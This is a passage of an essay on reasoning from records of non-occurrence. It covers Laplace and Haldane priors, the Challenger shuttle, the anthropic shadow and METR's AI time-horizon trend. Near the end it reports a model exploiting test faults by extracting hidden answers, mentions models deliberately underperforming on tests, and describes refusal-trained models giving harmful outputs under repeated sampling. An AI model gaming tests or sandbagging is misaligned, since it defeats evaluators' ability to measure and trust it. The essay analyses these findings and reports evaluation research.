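In 1921 Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch proposed a repair, which Jeffreys credited partly to Broad. They argued that a law people take seriously should have a prior probability above zero. In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane worked out how this affects the rule of succession. According to Wagenmakers and colleagues, his paper also contains the first Bayes factor ever calculated.

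By default, Haldane gave the law a probability of one half and spread the other half uniformly over all values of *p*. If the event is impossible, 70 trials without it were certain. If it is possible, the chance of 70 such trials was 1/71, which is the chance that *p* is the lowest of 71 numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The Bayes factor is therefore 71, which turns even odds into 71 to 1 and raises the probability that the event will never happen from 50% to 71/72, or 98.6%.

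Laplace's rule gives the same number for the next trial alone. Under Haldane's prior, the event can happen only if the law is false, which has a probability of 1/72, and even then it has only a 1/72 chance of happening on the next trial, so the overall chance is 1 in 5,184. The chance of an exception therefore falls with the square of the number of trials, which Haldane thought "a more reasonable estimate of the validity of an induction".

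Haldane's calculation assumes that someone had the hypothesis "never" in mind before the trials began. A person who expected some law but did not know whether it would be "never" or "always" has to split the probability between them, and the first trial only rules one of them out. Wagenmakers and colleagues show that this halves the Bayes factor, to 35.5 in this example. If "never" and "always" each start at 25%, the probability of "never" still rises to 97%.

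A prior of one half is high for the claim that something is impossible. If the prior is 10% instead, with the other 90% spread uniformly as before, the prior odds are 1 to 9. The Bayes factor is still 71, so the posterior odds are 71 to 9. Seventy failures raise the probability of "impossible" from 10% to about 89%.

The apparent strength of this argument for "never" depends on the uniform prior for the case in which the event is possible. Under that prior, if the event can happen at all, it had an even chance of happening on the first trial, and there was a 96% chance that *p* was above 4%. The 70 failures mostly refuted the idea that the event is common. Winkler and colleagues similarly criticize using such priors for rare medical events, since no sensible person thinks beforehand that a new drug is as likely as not to harm more than half the people who take it.

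Suppose instead that people who thought the event possible expected its chance to average 1 in 300 per trial. The beta(1,299) distribution is a convenient way to represent this. Someone who started with a uniform prior would arrive at it after seeing 298 trials without the event. On this prior, a possible event had an 81% chance of being absent from all 70 trials (299/369, by the horizon formula). An impossible event was certain to be absent, so the Bayes factor in favor of "impossible" is only 369/299, or 1.23. This raises the probability of "impossible" from 10% to about 12%.

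As with the fifty dry years by the river, the strength of the evidence depends on how often people would have expected the event to happen if it were possible. To reach 89% with the beta(1,299) prior, someone would need a Bayes factor of 71, which would take 20,930 trials without the event. A higher starting point would not make the record more informative. Someone who began at 50% would end at only 55%.

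The table shows how the three priors compare after 70 trials without the event.

| Prediction | Uniform prior, nothing on "impossible" | 10% on "impossible", the rest uniform | 10% on "impossible", the rest averaging 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not on the next trial | 98.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Not in the next 71 trials | 50% | 94% | 86% |
| Not in the next 700 trials | 9% | 90% | 42% |
| Not in the next 7,000 trials | 1% | 89% | 16% |
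| Never | 0% | 89% | 12% |

Two people with the priors in the last two columns would agree almost exactly about the next trial and disagree completely about "never". Even many correct predictions in a row about the next trial would do little to show which of them is right about the long run.

A sceptic also can't use the uniform prior against people who never expected quick success, because it gives the first attempt an even chance, and hardly anyone who thinks machines will some day do a difficult job believes that. Tom Davidson's estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human) will arrive depend on the same choice of a first-trial probability. However, 70 failures are strong evidence against opponents who predicted success within ten attempts, whether or not the sceptic thinks success will never come.

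### Attempts at a prior for every problem

Several philosophers and computer scientists have looked for a general rule that would spare people from choosing a prior case by case. In 1952 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap published a family of rules in which the chance that the next trial has a given outcome is (*a* + *k*)/(*n* + *K*), where *a* is the number of times the outcome has occurred in *n* trials, *k* is a constant for that outcome and *K* is the sum of the constants for all outcomes. With two outcomes, setting both constants to 1 gives Laplace's rule. Like Laplace's, every rule in the family gives a universal generalization a probability of zero, a defect that critics complained about.

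Jaakko Hintikka and other philosophers removed the defect in the 1960s and 1970s by changing one assumption. Carnap's predictions for an outcome depended only on the number of trials and the number of times that outcome had occurred, while Hintikka's also depended on how many different outcomes had occurred. As long as only one kind has appeared, the hypothesis that no other ever will keeps some probability, which drops to zero when a second kind appears. As Wagenmakers and colleagues point out, this matches Haldane's approach, which the philosophers seem not to have known about. Evidence can then support the hypothesis of "never", but it does not determine how probable that hypothesis was at the start.

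Ristad claimed to avoid the difficulties of Laplace's rule without using any prior knowledge of the subject. By his formula, the chance of the event after 70 trials without it is 1 in 2,486, far below Laplace's 1 in 72. Only 1,911 sunrises would produce the confidence that Laplace drew from 1,826,213. But when there are two possible outcomes, his formula assigns a probability of one quarter, before any trial, to the event never happening in a sequence of any length. His strong predictions come from that starting assumption, which may be reasonable for the computer files he was trying to compress and much less so for other things.

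The most ambitious proposal is the universal prior that Solomonoff introduced and Hutter defends. It gives each hypothesis a weight that halves with every extra binary digit in the shortest computer program that describes it. "The event never happens" has a very short program, so it starts with a fair amount of probability, and a long record without the event raises that probability. Other simple hypotheses get weight too, such as "the event first happens on trial 1,048,576", because that number can be described briefly as 2²⁰. The prior therefore gives the event a higher chance on that trial than on the trials just before and after it. Hutter admits that this looks odd but does not find it completely absurd, because people did expect software to fail at the start of the year 2000.

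The universal prior offers little guidance for 70 trials. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every sequence. The weights also depend on which computer language the programs are in, and Hutter concedes that this can make predictions for short sequences arbitrary. He suggests adding everything scientists already know to the data, so that the sequence is no longer short. This may well be the right advice, but anyone who follows it is no longer arguing from the 70 failures alone.

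### Testing pure counting on arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good place to test these rules because the records can be enormous and mathematicians can sometimes prove whether a pattern continues forever. In 1742 Christian Goldbach suggested that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 8 is 5 + 3 and 50 is 47 + 3. Nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, but Wagenmakers and colleagues report that it holds for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, which is about 2 × 10¹⁸ cases without a failure.

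Another pattern concerns the number of primes up to a given number *x*. Near a large number *t*, roughly one number in ln *t* is prime, so adding up 1/ln *t* over all values up to *x* gives a good estimate. The exact form of this sum is called the logarithmic integral. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the logarithmic integral gives about 78,628. The estimate is slightly too high at every whole number from 2 to at least 10¹⁹.

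In 1914 the English mathematician J. E. Littlewood proved that this pattern fails, because the number of primes overtakes the estimate and falls behind it again infinitely often. Someone who judged by counting alone would still be at least as confident of the pattern as of Goldbach's conjecture. Nobody has identified a particular number at which the pattern fails, though mathematicians have shown that there is one below about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. For comparison, the observable universe contains an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms.

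If the pattern starts with a probability of one half, Haldane's rule makes it all but certain after 10¹⁹ successes that the pattern will never fail, yet it does fail. Laplace's rule gives "never" a probability of zero, which is correct in this case, but it also gives zero to Goldbach's conjecture, which most mathematicians believe. Both rules use only the number of successes, so they cannot treat the two patterns differently.

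Even in the pattern that fails, the inference to a single further case is excellent. Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak estimated in 1994, using some unproved hypotheses about primes, that only about one number in four million is an exception when large numbers are given less weight. A person who picked a large number using that weighting and predicted that the estimate would be too high would almost always be right. Wagenmakers and colleagues similarly say that even if Goldbach's conjecture turned out to be false, the successes so far would make it very likely that any particular unchecked even number is the sum of two primes.

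Mathematicians treat the two patterns differently for reasons that don't come from counting successes. Larger even numbers can usually be written as the sum of two primes in more ways. There are 6 ways for 100, 28 for 1,000 and 5,402 for 1,000,000. If Goldbach's conjecture had an exception, it would most likely have been among the small numbers, which people have already checked. With the logarithmic integral, small numbers are a misleading guide to large ones. The estimate is too high by a fairly steady margin, but the true count fluctuates irregularly around that margin, and the fluctuations very slowly grow relative to it. They combine strongly enough to make the estimate too low only at enormous sizes.

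The rules of Laplace and Haldane assume exchangeability, meaning that the order of the trials carries no information. Numbers do not meet this condition, because people can only ever check the small ones.

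## When future cases are unlike past ones

Records outside mathematics can be one-sided too. A favourite example in the eighteenth century was a man from a hot country who hears for the first time that water can turn solid. *The "Indian Prince" in Miracle Arguments of Hume and His Predecessors* (1998) traces the example from John Locke to Richard Price. In Hume's version, in *Of Miracles*, an Indian prince refuses to believe the first reports of frost.

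### The prince and the chicken

The prince had seen liquid water every day of his life. If he was twenty, that was about 7,300 days, and Laplace's rule would put the chance of ice the next day at about 1 in 7,300. That estimate might be reasonable for another day at home, but it doesn't apply to a Russian winter. His sample included no cold days, and another twenty years in the same climate would not have added any.

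Hume's verdict was that the prince "reasoned justly". Freezing was so unlike anything he knew that only very strong testimony should have convinced him. In a note, however, Hume limited what the prince could conclude. Putting water in a cold climate is "making a new experiment, the consequence of which is always uncertain". The people of Sumatra have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they "cannot reasonably be positive" about what happens to it there. The prince could therefore justly doubt the travellers, but he could not justly have announced that water never freezes. (Alan Turing complained in 1950 that people made a similar mistake about machines, judging all of them by the few kinds they had seen.)

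Hume's early critics turned his example of the prince who doubted reports of ice into an argument for miracles. Miracles, they said, are no more contrary to our experience than ice was to the prince's, so if unfamiliar circumstances can make ice credible, they can make anything credible. One answer is that the travellers could name the circumstance that made the difference, which was cold, and the prince could have gone to see for himself. An enthusiast who says only that future machines will be different names no such circumstance and gives no way to check.

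The second example comes from Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), in which a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. After 100 mornings with food, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1 in 102 that the next morning will bring none. That chance falls with every feeding, so a chicken that used the rule would be most confident of being fed on the day it died. Its past days included none on which it was heavy enough to eat. If the man was fattening it to eat, each meal brought that day closer, even though the chicken counted the meal as evidence of safety.

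Both examples violate exchangeability. A person who treats trials as exchangeable assumes that the order of the results doesn't affect their probability. If the event happens once in five trials, for example, it is as likely to have happened on the first as on the fifth. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that, for an endless series of trials, this amounts to assuming that every trial has the same unknown chance *p*.

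The chicken's mornings are not exchangeable, because a man fattening a bird is much more likely to kill it late than early. The prince's days at home may well be exchangeable with one another, but not with days in Muscovy, so a longer record would not have helped him or the chicken.

### Which cases to count and which pattern to project

Knowing how long other chickens had lived would have helped the chicken. Suppose every earlier chicken on the farm had died at about fifteen weeks. The chicken should expect to be safe in its fifteenth week if it goes by its own mornings, but to die if it goes by the other chickens' lives. Both records are accurate. It is difficult to choose between them because every case belongs to many classes, and the event can have a different frequency in each. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

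The owners of the riverside house have the same problem. Suppose that one in 1,000 houses in their county floods in a typical year, but one in 50 of those close to the river does. The second figure seems more relevant, and a figure for riverside houses with equally high doorsteps would seem even more so. But each narrower class contains fewer houses, and the narrowest contains only their own house next year, which has no record yet. To choose a class, the owners need to know what makes houses flood. Norton thinks every induction depends on local facts of this kind.

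Anyone who argues that no machine has done a job in seventy years is grouping the first electronic computers with today's AI systems. By Laplace's rule, seventy years without a success give a 1 in 72 chance of success next year. If only the machines of the last three years are comparable, the chance is 1 in 5. Enthusiasts are just as free to choose their cases, by counting only the jobs that machines have already learnt to do.

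Even people who agree on the class can disagree about the pattern. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented word, "grue". Suppose an object is grue if it is examined before 2040 and is green, or is not examined before 2040 and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so each is also grue. Enumerative induction therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two generalizations conflict about any emerald first examined in 2040 or later, which will be green if the first is true and blue if the second is.

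Most people object that "grue" is a trick, because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2040 and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2040 and bleen otherwise", and they could object that the definition of "green" mentions a date. Goodman's solution was that we should make predictions with "green" because people have often done so in the past and have hardly ever used "grue". This describes what people do, but it is hard to see why the history of a word should be a guide to the colour of emeralds.

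A generalization that predicts a change is sometimes the true one. "The man feeds the chicken every morning" and "the man feeds the chicken until it is heavy enough to eat" both fit the same hundred mornings, but the second is correct. The man has a reason to change what he does, whereas in the "grue" case nobody knows of anything that would turn emeralds blue in 2040. With "no machine can do this job until engineers build one with enough memory", there is also a known reason to expect the change, provided that memory is what the job requires.

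### When effort grows

A record can also mislead if people try harder each year. Suppose a laboratory is looking for a compound that kills a certain bacterium. It tests one compound in the first year and doubles the number each year. After five years it has tested 31 compounds without success, and it plans to test 32 in the sixth.

If each year is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 7 chance of success in the sixth year. If each compound is a trial, the formula for longer horizons gives a chance of (31 + 1)/(31 + 32 + 1), or one half, that the next 32 will all fail, and so the same chance that at least one will succeed.

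The gap widens with time. After 70 years of doubling, the laboratory would have tested 2⁷⁰ − 1 compounds, with another 2⁷⁰ to test in year 71. The chance of success in year 71 is still 1/2, whereas counting years as trials gives 1/72. No laboratory could double its work for that long, but the answer is one half in every year, because each year's tests outnumber all the earlier ones put together by one. If effort grows by 10% a year instead, the chance in year 71 is about 9%, still more than six times the figure from counting years. (Some estimates of when AGI will arrive use research effort as the unit of trial for this reason.)

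Counting compounds instead of years does not always favour the optimist, because it also increases the number of failures. The figure of one half comes from a uniform prior, which gives zero probability to the hypothesis that no compound works. Haldane's prior initially gives that hypothesis a probability of 50%. After 31 failed compounds, the probability rises to 97%, and the chance of success in the sixth year is only 1.5%. If years are the trials, five failures raise it to 86%, and the chance of success is 2%. Growing effort is therefore a reason to expect success soon only if one is already fairly confident that success is possible.

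The calculation also assumes that every compound has the same chance of working. Later compounds might be less likely to work if chemists test the most promising ones first, or more likely if chemists learn from their failures.

### The level and the trend

Engineers usually learn from their failures, so measuring how close each attempt came can be more informative than counting attempts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, does this for software work. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance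 is 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

METR (2026) estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It estimates at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026. The horizon therefore grew more than 270-fold in three years, or about eight doublings.

For most of those three years, people could truthfully say that no model managed day-long tasks. If a day means eight working hours and "manages" means succeeding half the time, the claim held for every model METR measured by the end of 2025. Someone reasoning by enumerative induction would have concluded that the next model would fail too.

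The same measurements supported the opposite conclusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. In earlier years the horizon had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would take three doublings, or until around November 2026, to reach eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 probably passed eight hours in February 2026, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

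Both arguments are inductions from the same set of models, but one projects the level ("no system has done this") and the other projects the trend ("the limit keeps moving"). If someone shuffled the models so that nobody could tell which came first, it would still be true that none of them had reached eight hours, but the trend would disappear. Anyone who treats the models as exchangeable ignores their order in the same way, and so loses the information that the claim was about to fail.

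People who use the trend can still get the speed wrong. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra extended the trend, added a little for possible acceleration, and predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after the estimate for Opus 4.6 came out, she thought her forecast was much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

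### How reliable the longest measurements are

She did not take the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had few very long tasks, and the human time for many of them was a guess. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR (2026) also reported that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

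Cheating creates another difficulty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test instead of solving the task, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated these attempts.

The rate of growth seems more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours could then be anything from 7 to 37 hours, so it is not quite certain that the model had passed eight. But at the recent rate of growth, a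 model with a horizon of 7 hours is only about a month behind one with a horizon of 8.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. About three of the eight doublings in time horizon since GPT-4 fall in that easier range, so the early part of the trend probably exaggerates how much the models improved. This does not explain the later doublings, which took models well past 30 minutes.

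METR has since added much longer tasks. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update shows some capabilities still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

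### Reasons to expect the trend to end

Growth that looks exponential often turns out to be the first part of an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts at 1 and follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
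| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the two projections differ by about 3%, far less than the uncertainty in any recent time-horizon estimate. By year 15 one is more than thirty times the other. Goodman's "grue" example raises the same problem, because two patterns fit every observation so far but lead to different predictions about later ones.

METR does not fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no sign that growth is slowing, and because small differences in the early part of such a curve can lead to very different ceilings. These are good reasons not to publish an estimate of the ceiling, but they do not show that no ceiling exists. Inferring that growth will never slow because it has not slowed yet is also an argument from non-occurrence, and it is no stronger than the sceptic's.

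A trend also ends if something that drives it runs out. Newsroom America credits much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. If developers achieved part of this progress by giving reinforcement learning a growing share of their computing power, progress from that source has to end, because the share cannot exceed 100%. Spending cannot outgrow the economy forever either. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

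METR reached a different view after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. They attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead.

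If AI is speeding up AI research, one input is growing rather than running out. But outsiders cannot check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much". For now, it is better to treat the report as the opinion of well-placed observers than as a conclusive measurement.

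Naam also objects that the trend may be real but belong to the wrong reference class. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score the results, while most real work is messier. Using figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

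Some of this gap arises because METR's human times are for skilled people who are new to the project. By the estimate Naam cites, an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster, which would still leave a gap of three or four times. His figure for OpenAI also includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. But his data make it doubtful that models can reliably do a day of real work, even if they can do day-long benchmark tasks half the time.

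A constant gap would only cause a delay, since a model whose task length doubles every four months closes a 33-fold gap in less than two years. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend implied. Four months is a short period from which to conclude that the gap will keep widening, and anyone who distrusts METR's trend should be at least as careful with this one.

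Even if progress slows, as some people expect, it may still reach much longer tasks. Going from 16 hours to 2,048 hours, about a working year, takes seven doublings. At four months each, they would take a little over two years. If the first took four months and each later one took 50% longer than the one before, they would take nearly eleven years. If each took twice as long as the one before, they would take about forty-two. A sceptic who argues from an S-curve that a task will never be done has to show that the ceiling lies below that task, and the early part of the curve gives almost no information about where the ceiling is.

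## When the record could miss the event

Counts and trends are only as reliable as the records behind them. Suppose the owners of the riverside house look for any mention of the river flooding it in the fifty years before they moved in, and find none. How strongly this suggests there was no flood depends on how likely they were to find a mention if the house had flooded.

### How much an empty record is worth

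Call that probability *d*. If there was no flood, the owners were bound to find nothing, leaving aside false reports. If there was one, they had a chance of 1 − *d* of finding nothing. The Bayes factor in favour of "no flood" is therefore

1/(1 − *d*)

If the owners searched a local newspaper that reported nine floods in ten, *d* is 0.9 and the factor is 10. If they had only a few old letters, *d* might be 0.2, which gives a factor of 1.25. Someone who started with even odds and found no mention of a flood would be 91% confident that none had happened if they had searched the newspaper, but only 56% confident if they had read the letters.

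By this formula, absence of evidence is evidence of absence unless *d* is zero, despite the common saying that it is not. But it can be very weak evidence. In a passage quoted on the economics site Econlib, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of gaps in the fossil record. Fossils form so rarely that failing to find one of an intermediate species is hardly any evidence that the species never existed.

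A low *d* also weakens the rule of three, which gives an upper limit only for the rate of recorded events. After 70 trials with no recorded event, that limit is about 4%. If only one event in five is recorded, the event could be happening on as many as 21% of trials.

### Near misses counted as successes

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the accident, that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

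The 24 flights could not settle this disagreement. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05 gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 12% per flight, far above even the engineers' estimate. If the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance that all 24 flights would return. The clean record therefore favoured the managers' figure over the engineers' by a factor of only 1.27.

Other rockets suggested a higher risk. The shuttle used two solid-fuel boosters, and 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that special care might bring the rate for a mature design just below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that these rockets were uncrewed, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

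There had also been warning signs on the flights. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster, and on several flights hot gas got past the putty in front of them and eroded the rubber. The designers had not expected any erosion. In one case the gas eroded a third of a ring's radius. Officials claimed "a safety factor of three" because, in an experiment, a ring had not failed until it was cut to a depth of one radius. Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge has not fallen down, but it has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

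In a lecture on the investigation, Feynman (1987) said that when the seals leaked a little and the flight succeeded, NASA took this to mean that the leaks were not serious. A rough calculation shows the error. Suppose that gas damages a seal on one flight in three, and that one time in twenty the damage goes all the way through and destroys the shuttle. The chance of losing the shuttle is then 1 in 60 per flight. The chance that 24 flights will all return is two in three, but about eight of them will come back with damaged seals. Counting those eight flights only as successes ignores the best evidence of the danger.

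Nobody understood why the damage was worse on some flights than on others or could say how bad it might get. Temperature was probably one reason, since cold rubber is stiffer and slower to close a gap. It was 29°F when *Challenger* took off, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F. Like the Indian prince who had never seen a winter, NASA had no experience of launching a shuttle in such cold.

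NASA's record for the shuttle's main engines looked clean partly because of how NASA defined failure. The US aviation regulator counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA found many cracked blades, but some people there argued that only a blade that broke right through should count, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman contrasted this with the team that checked the shuttle's software, which treated any error in final testing as very serious and studied how it had arisen, even though it had done no harm.

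People who track what machines can't do can make a similar mistake. If they record only whether a machine has finished a job, a machine that failed at the last step counts the same as one that never started.

### Survivorship and the anthropic shadow

An astronaut who judged the shuttle only by the flights she had come back from would find a perfect record, however dangerous the shuttle was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that humanity is in a similar position. People can find traces of eruptions and asteroid impacts that their ancestors survived, but not of a catastrophe that wiped out their ancestors, because then they would never have been born. The paper uses "anthropic shadow" to mean the range of events that people cannot observe for this reason.

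One of its examples is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on all of them. The other 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on only 50. Of the 550 planets that still have people, 50 would have an eruption in their past, or 1 in 11. The true chance was 1 in 2, 5.5 times as high.

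The gap grows as eruptions become deadlier. If nobody could survive one, no planet with people on it would have one in its record, whatever the risk. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to wipe out humanity, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He argues that the conclusion leaves out important evidence, namely that humanity has survived. If deadly eruptions were frequent, humanity probably would have died out.

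Suppose that people have lived through eleven of these million-year periods, find exactly one eruption in their past, and want to know whether the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11 per period. Surviving all eleven periods is about 281 times more probable if the chance is 1 in 11. Among survivors, finding exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times more probable if the chance is 1 in 2, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives a Bayes factor of about 72 in favour of 1 in 11, the rate in the record. Someone who tossed a possibly biased coin eleven times and got one head would calculate the same factor for the same two chances, even though the tosses don't affect anyone's survival.

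Survivorship does mislead in other cases. In one of Thomas's examples, a man looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He learns almost nothing about the diet, because he would have found the same thing even if it were unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all of them had lived to 100, their survival would have been good evidence for the diet.

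Thomas argues that people's survival can be informative even though they could not have observed their own extinction. He imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history. Her existence does not depend on eruptions there, so she could have found that everyone on Earth had died. When she finds that people have survived, she should conclude that deadly eruptions are rare. People on Earth know the same facts, and Thomas sees no reason why being from Earth should lead them to a different conclusion.

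A defender of the anthropic shadow could reply that with enough planets, people will survive on some of them however high the risk, and only survivors can ask the question. Humanity would then be more like the centenarians. Philosophers disagree about what people should infer from their own existence, and Thomas expects his assumptions about this to be controversial. His position still seems stronger, because people know that this planet survived, not just that some planet did.

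If he is right, humanity's long survival is evidence about natural risks. Our species is about 200,000 years old. If the annual risk of extinction has been constant, the rule of three puts its upper limit at about 1.5 in 100,000. The limit is low, but it doesn't show that extinction will never happen. It also applies only to dangers that people have faced all along, such as asteroids and volcanoes. New technologies have no comparable record, and Thomas agrees that there is little evidence about new kinds of catastrophe.

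### Tests that do not bring out an ability

When an AI model fails a test, the testers learn that it did not succeed with the prompt, tools and number of attempts they gave it. This is evidence that the model lacks the ability, but the strength of the evidence again depends on *d*, the chance that the test would have revealed the ability if the model had it.

The number of attempts can make a large difference. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 200. If testers give it ten attempts, it has a 95% chance of failing them all. Someone who gives it 1,000 attempts, and can recognise a correct answer, has a better than 99% chance of getting one.

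Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this effect by giving 313 harmful requests, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, to five small models whose developers had trained them to refuse. For each request, they first generated one answer by always choosing the most probable next word, then generated 10,000 answers with some randomness in the choice of words. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

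| Model | Single answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Someone who saw only the single answers would have thought that Llama-3.1-8B almost always refused and was exactly as safe as Qwen2.5-7B. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, so the second column may be somewhat too high. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests by mistake. Such errors could not explain all the results, since Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4 scored far below 63% with the same judge. But even a much lower error rate would matter for the models at the bottom of the table.

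Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A model that refused one version 10,000 times might therefore answer another version quite often.

Better tools and information can also turn a failure into a success. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a language model that imitated the software tools a coding agent uses, such as file systems and web searches. A second system tried to tell the imitations from real sessions. At first the imitations passed as real only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the imitating model a copy of the code the agent had been working on, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to other sources. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the second system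 were only guessing. If the testers had stopped after the first attempt, they might have concluded that the model could not imitate the tools convincingly.

A model may also deliberately do worse than it could, in which case even a generous test can miss an ability.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Developers face this problem whenever they release a model, because users will send it far more prompts than any tester could. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a failure that one prompt in a hundred million causes. A test with a million prompts would probably miss it, but ten billion prompts from users would trigger it about a hundred times.

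In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to predict such failures from tests in which none occurred. They measured the probability that the model would give the unwanted answer to each prompt, instead of recording only whether it did. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can calculate the probability of a particular answer directly, even if the model would give it only once in a hundred million attempts.

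They then looked at how the probability for the riskiest prompt rises with the number of prompts. Suppose that the riskiest of 100 prompts produces the unwanted answer with a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 with a probability of 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the number of prompts by ten has halved the exponent, from −8 to −4. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 10⁻², or 1%, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a probability of 10%. The unwanted answer would almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000 prompts, but the probabilities from that test would still reveal the rising risk.

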